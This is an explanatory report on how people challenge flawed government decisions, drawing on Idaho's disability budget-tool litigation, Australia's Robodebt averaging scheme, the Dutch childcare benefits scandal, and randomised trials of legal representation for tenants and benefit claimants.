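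The plaintiffs' lawyers did not approve the plan. Judge Winmill wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) that the department could then have asked the court to approve it. The department did not, so he did not have to decide whether a Medicaid employee could be a suitable representative. The ruling does not report how many people had used a paid helper under the existing arrangement or how their appeals turned out, so evidence on whether such help works has to come from evaluations of advocacy elsewhere.

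### The secret manual

The settlement set a goal of two years for the new tool, but it took far longer. After three years, the plaintiffs asked the court to require completion within 120 days, while the department wanted until January 2023 and later, citing the pandemic, until January 2024. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2020) records an estimate from the outside experts that the tool itself would take about eight months. It also notes that the department was still calculating budgets with the tool that the court had found unconstitutional. A state disability council reasonably supported taking several years over the related changes to services, so that disabled people and their families could help design them.

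The court eventually set a deadline of June 2022. By then the department had chosen an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale, published by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. For each of 49 activities, the assessor and the participant try to agree on ratings from 0 to 4 for what type of support the participant needs, how often and for how long. Participants would see the rating scales and their own scores but not the user's manual, which gives more detailed guidance on, for instance, what an assessor should consider when rating someone's need for support in "interacting with community members".

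The plaintiffs' lawyers wanted the manual available on request to anyone whose budget had gone down. The department asked the court to forbid this, arguing that its new notice contained enough information and that the publisher would end the contract if participants got the manual. Yet the publisher was selling the manual on its website, with no explicit restriction on who could buy it.

Magistrate Judge Candy Dale of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho refused the request in her *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023). Following *Goldberg*, she reasoned that people must be able to see the evidence against them to show that it is untrue. Without the manual, a participant could not effectively question an assessor who insisted she had followed the instructions, and the assessment would remain a "black box". Judge Dale suggested that, as an alternative to releasing the manual,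 independent assessors trained in the scale and given access to the manual could help participants challenge their results and testify for them.

Her alternative may suit people with developmental disabilities better than a right to read the manual, since many of them would need someone to interpret it. The parties never tried it. The publisher would not let participants have the manual "under any circumstances" and had already let the contract lapse. The department later tried to reopen the question before Judge Winmill, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho refused in its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024), partly because the department had earlier told Judge Dale that it wanted a final ruling from her.

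The plaintiffs won their argument, and Idaho lost the use of the scale. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had reviewed the scale before the department chose it, but apparently nobody asked whether participants could see the manual. Other agencies could avoid this problem by settling that question before they sign a contract. According to the ACLU of Idaho, 20 states and the District of Columbia were using the scale in 2023.

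### Contempt and a new search

A condition on Idaho's federal pandemic funding added to the delay caused by the secret manual. In 2022, federal officials told the state that it would have to run the old and new assessments side by side for a time. The department decided that two assessments would burden participants too much and put off the new tool until after March 2024. In March 2025, Judge Winmill held the department in contempt of court because it had made that decision alone instead of looking for extra money or asking him to move the deadline. He described the ruling as a close call and accepted that the department had made serious efforts to comply.

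The department's penalty was modest: it had to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. The plaintiffs had also asked the judge to stop the old tool from setting budgets unless a participant chose it. Otherwise, the approved cost of each person's services would become that person's budget. This would have given people without helpers more protection from the faulty calculation. The judge refused because the change would need federal and legislative approval, might lead to waiting lists, and would take as much work as a new tool. After more than 13 years on the case, he wrote that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

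In November 2024 the judge had appointed Ruby Moore, the head of a disability advocacy organisation in Georgia, as special master. A special master is an outside expert who helps the parties carry out a settlement and reports to the judge. ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) lists what people using the services wanted her to do, including communicate in ways that people with different disabilities could follow, hold a listening tour of the state, and "treat us like human beings". In September 2025 Medicaid held online sessions about choosing another assessment.

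Idaho still had no new system when the ACLU updated its page on *K.W. v. Armstrong* that November. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (January 2026) describes the department as "back to square one" and still working with the plaintiffs' lawyers to identify a new budget model. The briefing attributes this to a court order to find a completely different model, but the court says that it ruled on access to the manual and that the publisher then refused to work with Idaho.

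In 2022, Idaho legislators raised the rates paid to care providers, partly to fund services planned under the new system. News From The States reports that the state withdrew part of that increase from July 2026, a cut of $21.8 million for the year, and that some lawmakers justified the cut by pointing out that the new budget tool had never arrived. Together with an earlier cut, this lowers the rates for residential support by 10 percent, and one provider warned that some providers could close. Participants may therefore lose their care providers even if their budgets stay frozen at current levels.

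## What inquiries found about Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Idaho's budget tool covered about 3,600 people, and one lawsuit was enough to freeze their budgets. Robodebt in Australia and the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands harmed far more people and lasted for years, even though people in both countries had a right to object. Very few Australians took a case to the tribunal, and the wins there didn't help anyone else. In the Netherlands, many parents objected but lost.

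### How Robodebt turned irregular pay into debt

Robodebt was a scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, some dating from 2010–11. It began in 2015 and, until November 2019, relied on averaging people's income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded that averaging did not give accurate results or comply with social security law.

Before Robodebt, staff reviewed the roughly 20,000 files a year in which tax records and declared income differed most. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services treated the tax record as enough to justify a debt, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it.

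The tax record showed a person's total earnings over a long period, often a whole year, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. The software spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a casual worker packs fruit from July to December and earns $1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. From January to June she has no work, correctly declares that she earned nothing, and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. She earned nothing while receiving it, so she owes nothing. But the software spreads her yearly earnings of $20,800 evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives $800 a fortnight. Someone who really earned $800 would lose $350 from each payment, which is half of the $700 above the threshold. The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid $350 in each of 13 fortnights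 and has a debt of $4,550.

Robodebt's calculation works for people whose pay never changes. According to the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), an interview with the legal scholar Terry Carney, the department's own data showed that only 7 percent of recipients had stable earnings.

The annual income in the letter is correct, and so is every declaration the fruit packer made. She would have trouble finding the mistake because it is in the step between them.

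Carney (2026) explains in *Australian Social Services Scandals* that the scheme reversed the burden of proof, so people who received a Robodebt notice had to disprove the debt. Someone who got a letter in 2017 about 2010–11 needed payslips that were about six years old, possibly from an employer that had closed. The department steered people towards a website and for a time deliberately left phone numbers off its notices. Madeleine Masterton, who later challenged her debt in court, told Victoria Legal Aid that the work of answering the notice was "incomprehensible". She said she could not imagine what it was like for people with a disability or those who spoke another language.

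### Counting the debts and the people

Published counts of Robodebt's victims range from 373,000 to 526,000, mainly because they measure different things. Carney (2020) reports the government's May 2020 estimate of how much it had to repay. *Accountability and justice*, the report of a later Senate inquiry, counted both the people the government had pursued for repayment and the larger group it had raised debts against. Carney's 2026 lecture gives the total that emerged from the Royal Commission.

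| Source | People | Debts | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carney, 2020 | 373,000 | 470,000 | $721 million | Estimated repayments |
| *Accountability and justice* | 381,000 | – | almost $752 million | People pursued for repayment |
| *Accountability and justice* | 433,000 | – | $1.73 billion | All debts raised |
| Carney, 2026 | 526,000 | 794,000 | $1.751 billion | Debts to repay or write off |

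The figures in the first two rows are close, so they probably cover much the same group at different dates. The last two rows differ by 93,000 people but only $21 million, or about $226 for each extra person. This suggests that the inquiries counted different cases as part of the scheme, rather than the second finding many large debts that the first had missed. A further settlement in 2025 cost $548.5 million, bringing the total to about $2.3 billion.

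None of the 794,000 debts had a legal basis. Some recipients may have under-declared their earnings and been paid too much, but the department had not proved it, because an average cannot show what anyone earned in a particular fortnight.

### The 220 rulings

Only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, according to Carney. That is roughly 400 debts. The tribunal did not label Robodebt cases, so the Royal Commission's staff had to search for them. The figure leaves out people who got a debt reduced by sending in payslips or through the internal review required before going to the tribunal.

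The tribunal heard social security cases in two tiers. First-tier hearings were private and their rulings unpublished, while an appeal to the second tier would have made both public. Carney, who was a member of the tribunal at the time, says in the University of Sydney interview that 220 first-tier rulings found against Robodebt and that the government appealed none of them. He gave the first of his own five rulings on 8 March 2017, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, and the government kept using averages for another 32 months.

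An applicant who won could have her own debt set aside, but the next person to receive a letter could not read the ruling or cite it. A lawyer with one client had no way of knowing that others had won on the same point. Even some tribunal members did not know about the rulings, because the government did not tell all of them or mention the rulings in later cases.

Some applicants may have lost their cases because of this. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found another 114 tribunal decisions that accepted averaging and concluded that they had been made without considering the relevant law. If the two counts cover the same body of cases, the government lost about 66 percent of the rulings on averaging. That is similar to the success rate for British disability appeals, and an official could have read it as a sign that averaging was often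 acceptable, even though none of the debts was lawful.

One ruling could have stopped averaging for everyone, but the department did not change its method. The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read a key 2017 ruling, because a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)). That is about 33 decisions per employee. Even if reading them all was impractical, the department needed only one person to recognise that a ruling affected the whole scheme.

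Delay was harmful because the software worked so fast. At Robodebt's peak, the department raised 20,000 debts a week, as many as its staff had previously raised in a year.

The government also avoided a court ruling for as long as it could. Masterton filed her case in February 2019. The government wiped her debt in May, shortly before the hearing, so the court had nothing left to decide. It also wiped the debt of a second applicant, Deanna Amato, but refused to pay interest on the money it had already taken from her, so her case continued. In November 2019 the government conceded that it could not defend the scheme, and abandoned it the next morning. Victoria Legal Aid represented both women.

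Carney is not neutral, since the department disregarded his rulings. But the Federal Court reached a similar view in the later class action. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the court's conclusion that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal, or by appealing so that a court could settle the question.

### Flags for vulnerable people

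Staff could put a "vulnerability indicator" on the file of someone who was, for example, homeless or ill. The indicator should have kept some people out of Robodebt and got others more help. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* summarises the finding that staff applied indicators inconsistently and that the indicators often lapsed, which left very vulnerable people in the scheme. In answers published by the Department of Social Services, a minister listed groups who got no extra support at the start, including people with intellectual impairments and people in full-time residential care. The minister was attacking political opponents, but the inquiry's recommendations address the same failure.

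The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Four of them concern these flags:

- **11.1:** document which people a compliance programme excludes, and build the exclusion into the technical specifications.
- **11.2:** record circumstances likely to affect someone's capacity to deal with a compliance check, whatever benefit she receives.
- **11.3:** stop flags from expiring automatically, and contact the person before removing one.
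- **11.4:** decide with advocacy groups, while designing a programme, how to treat the vulnerable people it will affect.

Recommendation 11.2 comes close to asking the agency to record a person's capacity to contest a decision. An exclusion based on such a record protects someone without her having to object, but only if the agency knows about her difficulty, so it would miss a woman with undiagnosed dementia. Even if the exclusions had worked perfectly, people who were not excluded would still have received false debts.

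The inquiry also suggested a national phone line or something similar to help advocates reach Centrelink, the welfare service (12.1). In November 2023, the government accepted this and the four recommendations on flags, at least in principle, but the flags may still not work. The agency could test them by sampling people whose disabilities it already knows about and checking what their files contain.

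The recommendation to publish significant first-tier rulings (20.4) has led to more definite change. Carney reports that a new tribunal has replaced the old one, and that the government can no longer keep adverse first-tier rulings hidden. A special panel can issue more authoritative decisions. The tribunal's leaders must refer systemic problems to ministers or department heads, whose responses will appear in annual reports. These reforms would have made the 220 rulings far more useful. The reforms still depend on enough people reaching the tribunal, and applicants must go through internal review first. The Administrative Review Council, a restored advisory body, is examining that step and the concerns Robodebt raised about it.

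There has been less progress on automation itself. Recommendation 17.1 asked the government to consider a legal framework with a clear path to review, plain explanations of how automated systems work, and access to their rules for independent experts. No such framework existed by early 2026. *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) includes one among the matters the government was considering in July. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General will lead the work. In September, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which is still before parliament according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

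The government's consultation paper left out Recommendation 17.2, which called for a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Carney thought a planned AI Safety Institute might at best do part of that job. In 2023 he had predicted that the reforms would guarantee against a second Robodebt. By 2026, after the Ombudsman had found another automated welfare system operating unlawfully, he argued that there were now good remedies for individual complaints but not for systemic errors.

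### Why Dutch parents objected and lost

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance, based on an estimate of their income and hours of childcare, and may have to repay some of it after the year ends. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk classification model, a program that learned from past cases, to score applications for likely errors or fraud. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, without seeing why they had scored so high. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

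The model selected some parents for scrutiny, and fraud teams also targeted everyone who used a particular childcare agency. Officials then decided what to demand from parents and whether to stop their benefit. Much of the scandal therefore concerns human decisions.

The all-or-nothing rule made the debts very large. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the benefit covers 80 percent. The parent must pay the remaining €2,000 but can prove only €1,500 of her payments. Under a proportionate rule, the benefit would cover 80 percent of the €9,500 in costs she had proved, or €7,600, and she would repay €400. Under the Dutch rule, she had to repay all €8,000.

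For years the highest Dutch administrative court, part of the Council of State, held that the law required this. A parent could therefore show that she had used the childcare and paid nearly everything she owed, and still lose. Officials followed the court's reading, as lower courts generally did. The court changed its position only in October 2019.

Parents also had trouble proving the facts. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the Dutch finance ministry to parliament, lists the conduct that the government now treats as signs of official bias. Officials stopped benefits without looking at the individual case, demanded too many documents, failed to ask again when something was missing, and cut or refused the benefit over the slightest irregularity. Some parents lost everything because they had supposedly not answered a letter.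 Some of them say they did answer, but the tax authority's systems contain no trace of it, so the records show them as having failed to respond.

The Dutch scandal came to light through persistent objectors and people with better access to information. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, fought for parents who had used one childcare agency, and the National Ombudsman criticised their treatment in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, an internal legal adviser who is now the state secretary responsible for redress, warned that the tax authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. Journalists and two members of parliament kept pressing for documents. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

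### Compensation for parents who come forward

Parents had to register for compensation by the end of 2023. The progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026) lists 69,577 registrations by December 2025, including some late ones that officials accepted for good reason. The government had recognised 43,753 of these parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400.

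Registrations rose from 8,927 in October 2020 to 47,900 a year later, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Herstellen wat is misgegaan* (2022). The number of parents the tax authority had wronged in earlier years cannot have grown fivefold. More parents came forward after the parliamentary inquiry brought publicity and they were offered a flat €30,000 following a quick check. The number who came forward in 2020 was therefore a very poor guide to how many had a claim.

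A first refusal was also a poor guide to whether a parent was a victim. About 14,740 parents whom the quick check had not recognised as victims were recognised after a full assessment, which allows more time and includes a conversation about what happened to them. Roughly two in five of those who went on to a full assessment succeeded, but another 5,286 applicants stopped after the first refusal. If they had equally good cases, about 2,200 of them would also have been recognised. The real number is probably lower, because some applicants had never received childcare benefit or had no children, and may have known their claims were weak.

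The scheme has some protections that do not require an objection. A personal case handler guides each parent through the full assessment. An independent committee reviews proposed refusals before they become final, and in 2025 it disagreed with just over 3 percent of them. Parents can also get free legal help. About 18 percent of parents who received a full assessment in the third quarter of 2025 objected to it. By comparison, one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached a tribunal. This comparison is loose because objecting to the agency is an earlier and easier step than going to a tribunal, and the Dutch parents had more money at stake. But it shows that people the state has treated badly will object in large numbers under some conditions.

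Of the objections that ended in a decision, 37 percent succeeded at least partly. Nearly half of all closed objections ended without a decision, for instance because the parent and the agency settled.

Much less is known about wronged parents who never registered. Early on, the government promised to look for victims its own systems had not identified, but the number of registrations does not show how many it missed. By the end of 2025, the agency had received 705 objections about late registration, so some people tried to register after the deadline. About 360 assessments were still open, some of them for registered parents the agency could not reach or who had moved without leaving an address. Since the agency lost contact with some parents who had asked for help, it has probably missed others who never asked.

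Some registered parents drop out later. Parents whose damage exceeds the standard compensation must apply again, and more than 20,000 had done so by June 2026. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five choose to tell their story to the foundation SGH instead of using a quicker online service. It also reports concern about 1,000 victims who registered with SGH but went no further. The government introduced a default for parents waiting on an older committee, which would have needed another ten to twenty years to clear its queue. From September 2026, parents who had not chosen a new route would normally move to the online service, but could switch. This helps people who do not answer letters, provided they had already joined the queue, though they still have to complete their claims.

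The government has also faced criticism for paying too many people. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises a newspaper investigation based on seven insiders and internal documents. In its July letter, the Ministerie van Financiën rejected the figure of 20,000. It argued that the mailing records show only that the tax authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied, and that only a new assessment of everyone could settle the matter. The scheme gives registered parents the benefit of the doubt, which must mean paying some who were not wronged. That seems reasonable when the authority's records are so unreliable, but it does not help parents who never registered.

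Children had even less chance to object, because the decisions were addressed to their parents. The children of one affected parent took the state to court themselves. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm to them, according to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

### Too few objections, or no chance of winning

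In terms of the earlier model, the main failure under Robodebt was the tiny chance that people would object to the tribunal, while in the Netherlands it was the tiny chance that parents who objected would win. These failures needed different remedies. There were exceptions in both countries, since at least 114 Australian rulings accepted averaging and some Dutch parents never answered the letters that cost them their benefit.

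More help with tribunal cases would have helped Australians a good deal, since about two thirds of the rulings on averaging went against the government. It would have helped far more people if the department had also had to publish those rulings and act on them. Before October 2019, Dutch parents needed a different reading of the law. More help with objections would mostly have brought them more defeats, although more defeats might have attracted attention sooner. A random audit would not necessarily have produced a different reading either, because an auditor who applied the all-or-nothing rule would have passed many of the worst decisions as correct.

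Neither case shows how often ordinary systems go wrong or how often people usually object. Governments set up inquiries after disasters, and a program that shortchanges a few hundred people without anyone noticing will not lead to one. The figure of one in 2,000 applies to Robodebt and cannot be used as the appeal rate for another scheme.

The cases are also weaker evidence than they seem that people who struggle to object fare worse than others. Almost nobody, whatever their abilities, got a tribunal ruling on Robodebt, so differences between groups at the tribunal can explain very little of the harm. People who could not find their old payslips may have fared worse at an earlier stage than people who could. The lapsed flags make that likely, but it can't be measured by counting tribunal cases.

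The two governments also differed in how much they could repair without hearing from the people affected. In 2020 Australia reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It could find the debts in its own records, and the same unlawful method had produced them all. Dutch officials had wronged parents in several ways and kept poor records of it, so the government relies on each parent's own account and has none from parents who never registered.

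## Trials and observational studies of people without lawyers

Lawyers helped to stop Robodebt and expose the Dutch scandal, but many people fight a decision without a lawyer. Courts call them self-represented litigants or, in England and Wales, litigants in person. In New York City's housing court, landlords mostly sue to evict tenants over unpaid rent. A 1993 study cited in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) estimated that 98 percent of landlords there had a lawyer, but only 12 percent of tenants did.

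If people lose good cases because they have no lawyer, giving them one should raise *s*, the chance that an objection succeeds. Researchers have tested this in a few randomised trials involving disputes with landlords and benefit officials, none of which concerned software. The findings should apply fairly well to an automated decision when the argument is about facts, such as what someone can manage at home. They are a poorer guide when the fault lies in a formula, because the lawyers in these trials never had to analyse one.

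### Who goes without a lawyer

Cost was the main reason people represented themselves in family disputes in England and Wales before the government reduced legal aid in 2013, according to the University of Exeter's *Litigants in person in private family law cases*. *Standing alone* (Vaughan, 2016) reports that after the reduction, two-thirds of advisers at the charity Citizens Advice saw more people going to court without representation. Some of these people found it a positive experience, but most found it difficult, time-consuming and emotionally draining. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Report on Access to Justice for Litigants in Person* (2011) lists the minimum that such people need, starting with objective advice they can trust.

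The largest of these interview studies is Canadian. Macfarlane (2013), in *The National Self-Represented Litigants Project*, drew on 259 self-represented litigants in Alberta, British Columbia and Ontario, as well as court staff, lawyers and community workers. Some litigants were recruited through courts and others through social media. Nearly 90 percent of them gave an in-depth individual interview, and the rest joined a focus group. These methods are a good way to learn what a court case demands of someone without a lawyer, but every litigant in the sample had got as far as a court case and was able to talk about it at length, so we can learn little from the study about people who gave up after the first letter.

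### Why comparing people with and without lawyers misleads

Vaughan also reports that litigants in person get worse results than people with lawyers. This does not show how much a lawyer would have helped them, because the two groups differ in other ways. Someone with the energy to find a lawyer probably also has the energy to find documents and witnesses, and lawyers can turn down weak cases. The US Board of Immigration Appeals credited a free legal help project with its clients' better results, but Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) point out in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* that the project picked the most meritorious cases.

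Selection can also make lawyers look harmful. Seven studies of American juvenile courts concluded that having a lawyer made a child more likely to be locked up or removed from home. Judges may have appointed lawyers mainly for the children they already expected to lock up. In an earlier trial, Stapleton and Teitelbaum (1972) randomly chose which children in two courts would be offered a lawyer. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports that the offer reduced findings of delinquency from 56 to 40 percent in one court and made no discernible difference in the other.

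Many studies also count only the cases that reached a hearing. If lawyers persuade people with hopeless cases to withdraw, the success rate at hearings rises even though no ruling changes. The same thing happened in the earlier model when a charity advised people which appeals to drop. This may save those people a wasted day, but it doesn't correct any more errors.

The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur tried to use the existing studies despite these problems. According to Greiner and Pattanayak, her review covers hearings where a representative appeared and gives upper and lower limits for the effect of representation instead of a single figure. The limits are necessarily wide. If 70 of 100 represented people win, anywhere from none to all 100 might have won alone, without further assumptions. Representation could therefore have raised their success rate by as much as 70 points or lowered it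 by as much as 30. Greiner and Pattanayak see no reason to think the true effect lies near the middle of such a range. They also object that the review, like the studies it uses, leaves out cases that ended before a hearing.

A randomised trial avoids most of this by offering help at random, so the people with and without an offer should be alike on average in energy, honesty and the strength of their cases.

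### Tenants in New York

Seron and colleagues ran their trial in Manhattan's housing court in 1993 and 1994. A paralegal approached tenants who were standing in line to answer a landlord's claim and asked whether they had a lawyer and were poor enough for legal aid. A legal aid lawyer then interviewed interested tenants to confirm that they faced eviction and could benefit from help. After this screening, a research assistant gave each tenant a numbered envelope containing their assignment. The trial assigned 134 tenants to get a lawyer and 134 to a control group, who returned to their places in line. Most of the lawyers were volunteers from corporate firms who knew little about housing law, and legal aid staff supervised them closely.

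The court gave judgment against 32 percent of the tenants assigned a lawyer and 52 percent of the control group. With groups of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 8 to 32 percentage points. Tenants assigned a lawyer were also less likely to default or fail to appear (16 percent against 28 percent), so the programme seems to have kept some tenants from dropping out as well as helping them argue. Their cases took longer, about 111 days instead of 82, but fewer came back to court after judgment.

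Only 56 percent of the tenants assigned a lawyer got one, and 4 percent of the control group found their own. If the assignment affected only the tenants who got a lawyer because of it, then about 52 percent of the group accounts for the whole 20-point gap, and having a lawyer reduced those tenants' chance of an adverse judgment by roughly 38 points. The article's summary gives a smaller contrast, with judgments against 22 percent of tenants with lawyers and 51 percent of those without. Those percentages fit a comparison of the 80 tenants who had a lawyer with the 188 who did not. Chance did not decide who was in those two groups, so the comparison of 32 with 52 percent is safer.

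If each case has one right outcome, the result also implies that the court decided a fair number of cases wrongly. Random assignment gave both groups a similar mix of strong and weak cases, so about the same share of tenants in each group deserved to lose. If that share was 32 percent, about a fifth of the control group lost when they should have won. If it was 52 percent, about a fifth of the other group escaped a judgment they deserved. If it was somewhere in between, there were wrong outcomes in both groups. We can't tell from the trial which of these is true, because nobody independently reviewed the merits of the cases.

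Court records also left out what happened to the tenants afterwards. A judgment may not lead to an eviction, and a landlord who agrees to make repairs may never make them.

### Unemployment benefits in Boston

Greiner and Pattanayak studied people in Massachusetts with disputed claims to unemployment benefits. After an official has decided a claim, either the claimant or the former employer can appeal, and an administrative law judge hears the evidence afresh. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a clinic run by law students under supervision, represented claimants in these hearings but could not take every case. From 2008 to 2010, 207 callers agreed to a random draw to determine whether the clinic would offer to represent them, and 78 received an offer.

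Of the callers with an offer, 76 percent won, compared with 72 percent of the rest. The effect of an offer could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points worse to 16 points better, or to 9 points better with some statistical modelling, so a large benefit is unlikely. The offer did delay decisions. Rulings came an average of 53 days after the clinic's interview with an offer and 37 days without. For callers appealing a refusal, the delay was about eight to ten days. About a third of the clinic's clients had been wrongly refused by an official and would eventually win, and they probably went without income for that much longer.

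The clinic gave callers without an offer the names of other services, and about 39 percent of these callers found a representative elsewhere. Greiner and Pattanayak call people who would find a representative without the clinic's offer "Go-Getters" and the others "Regulars". An offer should make the most difference to Regulars, but the researchers could not tell which of the people with an offer were Regulars, since those people never had to look elsewhere. Their estimate of the effect of actually having a representative therefore ranges from 14 points worse to 23 points better.

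An observational study of Boston unemployment appeals from 2006 had attributed a gain of 19 to 24 points to representation. Greiner and Pattanayak present the contrast with their own result as a warning about selection. The warning is sound, but their trial does not rule out a gain of 19 points, which is within their range.

They offer three explanations for the lack of a clear benefit, and suspect that the first matters a good deal:

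- The clinic's callers were unusually likely to win anyway. Among callers without an offer who were appealing a refusal, 65 percent won, compared with 47 percent across the state.
- The judges took an active part. They questioned witnesses first, and an official had already collected the relevant documents.
- The disputes may have been simple enough for people to handle alone.

### A lawyer for the whole case or for one day

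Legal services that cannot represent everyone often give many people a little help instead. Greiner and colleagues compared limited help with full representation in a trial of 184 people facing eviction north of Boston. Everyone first either attended a one- to two-hour class on the eviction process, with help filling in court forms, or met a staff lawyer. Then 85 of them were randomly selected for an offer of full representation. The other 99 could use a "lawyer for the day", who would negotiate for them in the court hallway and in mediation but would not file motions or argue before the judge.

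People offered full representation received an average of 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time, and the others an estimated 1.7 hours. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in who kept their home, what the dispute cost them, or how much work it made for the court. A trial of this size could detect only large differences, so full representation may still have helped somewhat. Greiner and colleagues argue that such trials are still useful because legal aid has to turn many people away. In the time they spent on the 85 people offered full representation, lawyers could have given about 620 people the lighter help.

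Everyone in the study had some help, so it did not test what happens without any. Even help filling in the forms could matter. In Massachusetts, a tenant who asks the landlord for evidence within a week of the lawsuit's start automatically gets the trial postponed by two weeks. Tenants who don't know the rule lose that time, but they could learn it in a class and use it without a lawyer.

In a companion trial in a Massachusetts District Court, where the control group had also received help with forms, an offer of full representation made a much larger difference to whether people kept their homes. *Randomized Evaluation*, a presentation by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, describes how the two trials differed. In the District Court trial, the legal aid service sought people out early, screened them individually and litigated aggressively. In the other trial, nearly every case went straight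 to a court employee called a housing specialist, who predicted how the case would end and pushed hard for a settlement. Only 7 of the 137 cases that reached court had any hearing of evidence.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | People | What chance offered | What the others had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seron and colleagues | 268 tenants | A lawyer, usually a volunteer | Judges known for helping; 4% found a lawyer | Judgment against 32%, compared with 52% |
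| Greiner and Pattanayak | 207 benefit claimants | A supervised law student | Active judges; about 39% found a representative | 76% won, compared with 72% |
| Greiner and colleagues | 184 people facing eviction | Full representation | Help with forms and a lawyer for the day | No clear difference |

The gap in help between the groups explains part of the pattern. It was largest in New York, where the control group went back to the line, and the effect there was large. But many New York tenants never got the lawyer they were assigned, so the gap in representation was about as wide in Boston, and something else must explain the difference between those two trials. The Boston callers had less room to improve, because nearly three-quarters of them won without an offer of help.

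Active judges explain less than they first appear to. The New York court gave the trial's cases to three judges with a reputation for fairness and for helping people without lawyers, yet tenants assigned a lawyer in the trial were still 20 percentage points less likely to have a judgment against them. A helpful judge may be enough when an official has already put the file together, but is less likely to be enough when the other side nearly always has a lawyer and the law is as complicated as New York's rent rules.

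A finding that lawyers make no difference can also mean that the process is bad. Stapleton and Teitelbaum attributed the lack of effect in one of their juvenile courts to informal procedures, which let the judge discourage lawyers from asserting a child's rights. The Massachusetts housing specialists may have settled cases so fairly that a lawyer had little to add, or pressed so hard that a lawyer could do little. The win rates would look the same either way, so someone would have to review the settlements independently to find out, much as an auditor would review a random sample of benefit decisions.

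New York's later programme, which offered free lawyers to tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line, provides stronger evidence that lawyers help on a large scale. *The effects of legal representation on tenant outcomes in housing court* uses the programme's gradual introduction and court data from 2016 to 2019. Tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to have a judgment for possession against them, and money judgments were smaller. The programme was not randomised, so other changes in the same areas could have contributed. But the gradual introduction removes much of the usual bias, because whether a tenant gained a lawyer depended partly on when the programme began to cover her and less on how hard she looked for one.

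### People who never ask for help

All three trials enrolled only people who had already taken several of the steps needed to object. The New York tenants had received the landlord's claim, had understood that they had to answer it, and had come to court. The Boston claimants had phoned a law clinic. The trials therefore excluded people who never responded, such as tenants who ignored the landlord's papers.

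The trials also do not show separately how people with limited capacity to contest fared. Greiner and Pattanayak compared callers by education, sex, race, marital status and language, but not disability. About 87 percent of the callers spoke English at home, and only 8 percent needed an interpreter at the hearing. The eviction trial's design came closer to addressing this group. The Boston Bar Association's task force wanted to offer full representation to people whose disability was connected with the reason for the eviction, people accused of related crimes, and people at risk of a substantial injustice, partly because of their vulnerability. The researchers could not establish how closely the legal aid service had followed these criteria.

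The trials therefore measure changes in *s* only among people who object. In the earlier model, 50 wronged people without help objected and 25 of them won. Raising the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, about the size of the difference in New York, would correct 35 errors instead of 25. Doubling the number who object would correct 50, even if the chance of winning stayed the same. A service with a fixed budget might correct more errors by finding people who haven't objected than by giving its existing callers better lawyers.

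How a service finds its clients may also determine how much it can help them. Greiner and Pattanayak suspect that phone lines, which can be busy, select the persistent callers who need a lawyer least, and they want future research to focus on outreach and intake. The trials with larger effects fit this suspicion. In New York a paralegal approached tenants in line, and in the District Court the service made the first contact. But the trials differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of outreach. A better test would randomise how a service makes contact, for example by giving some people a phone number and visiting others.

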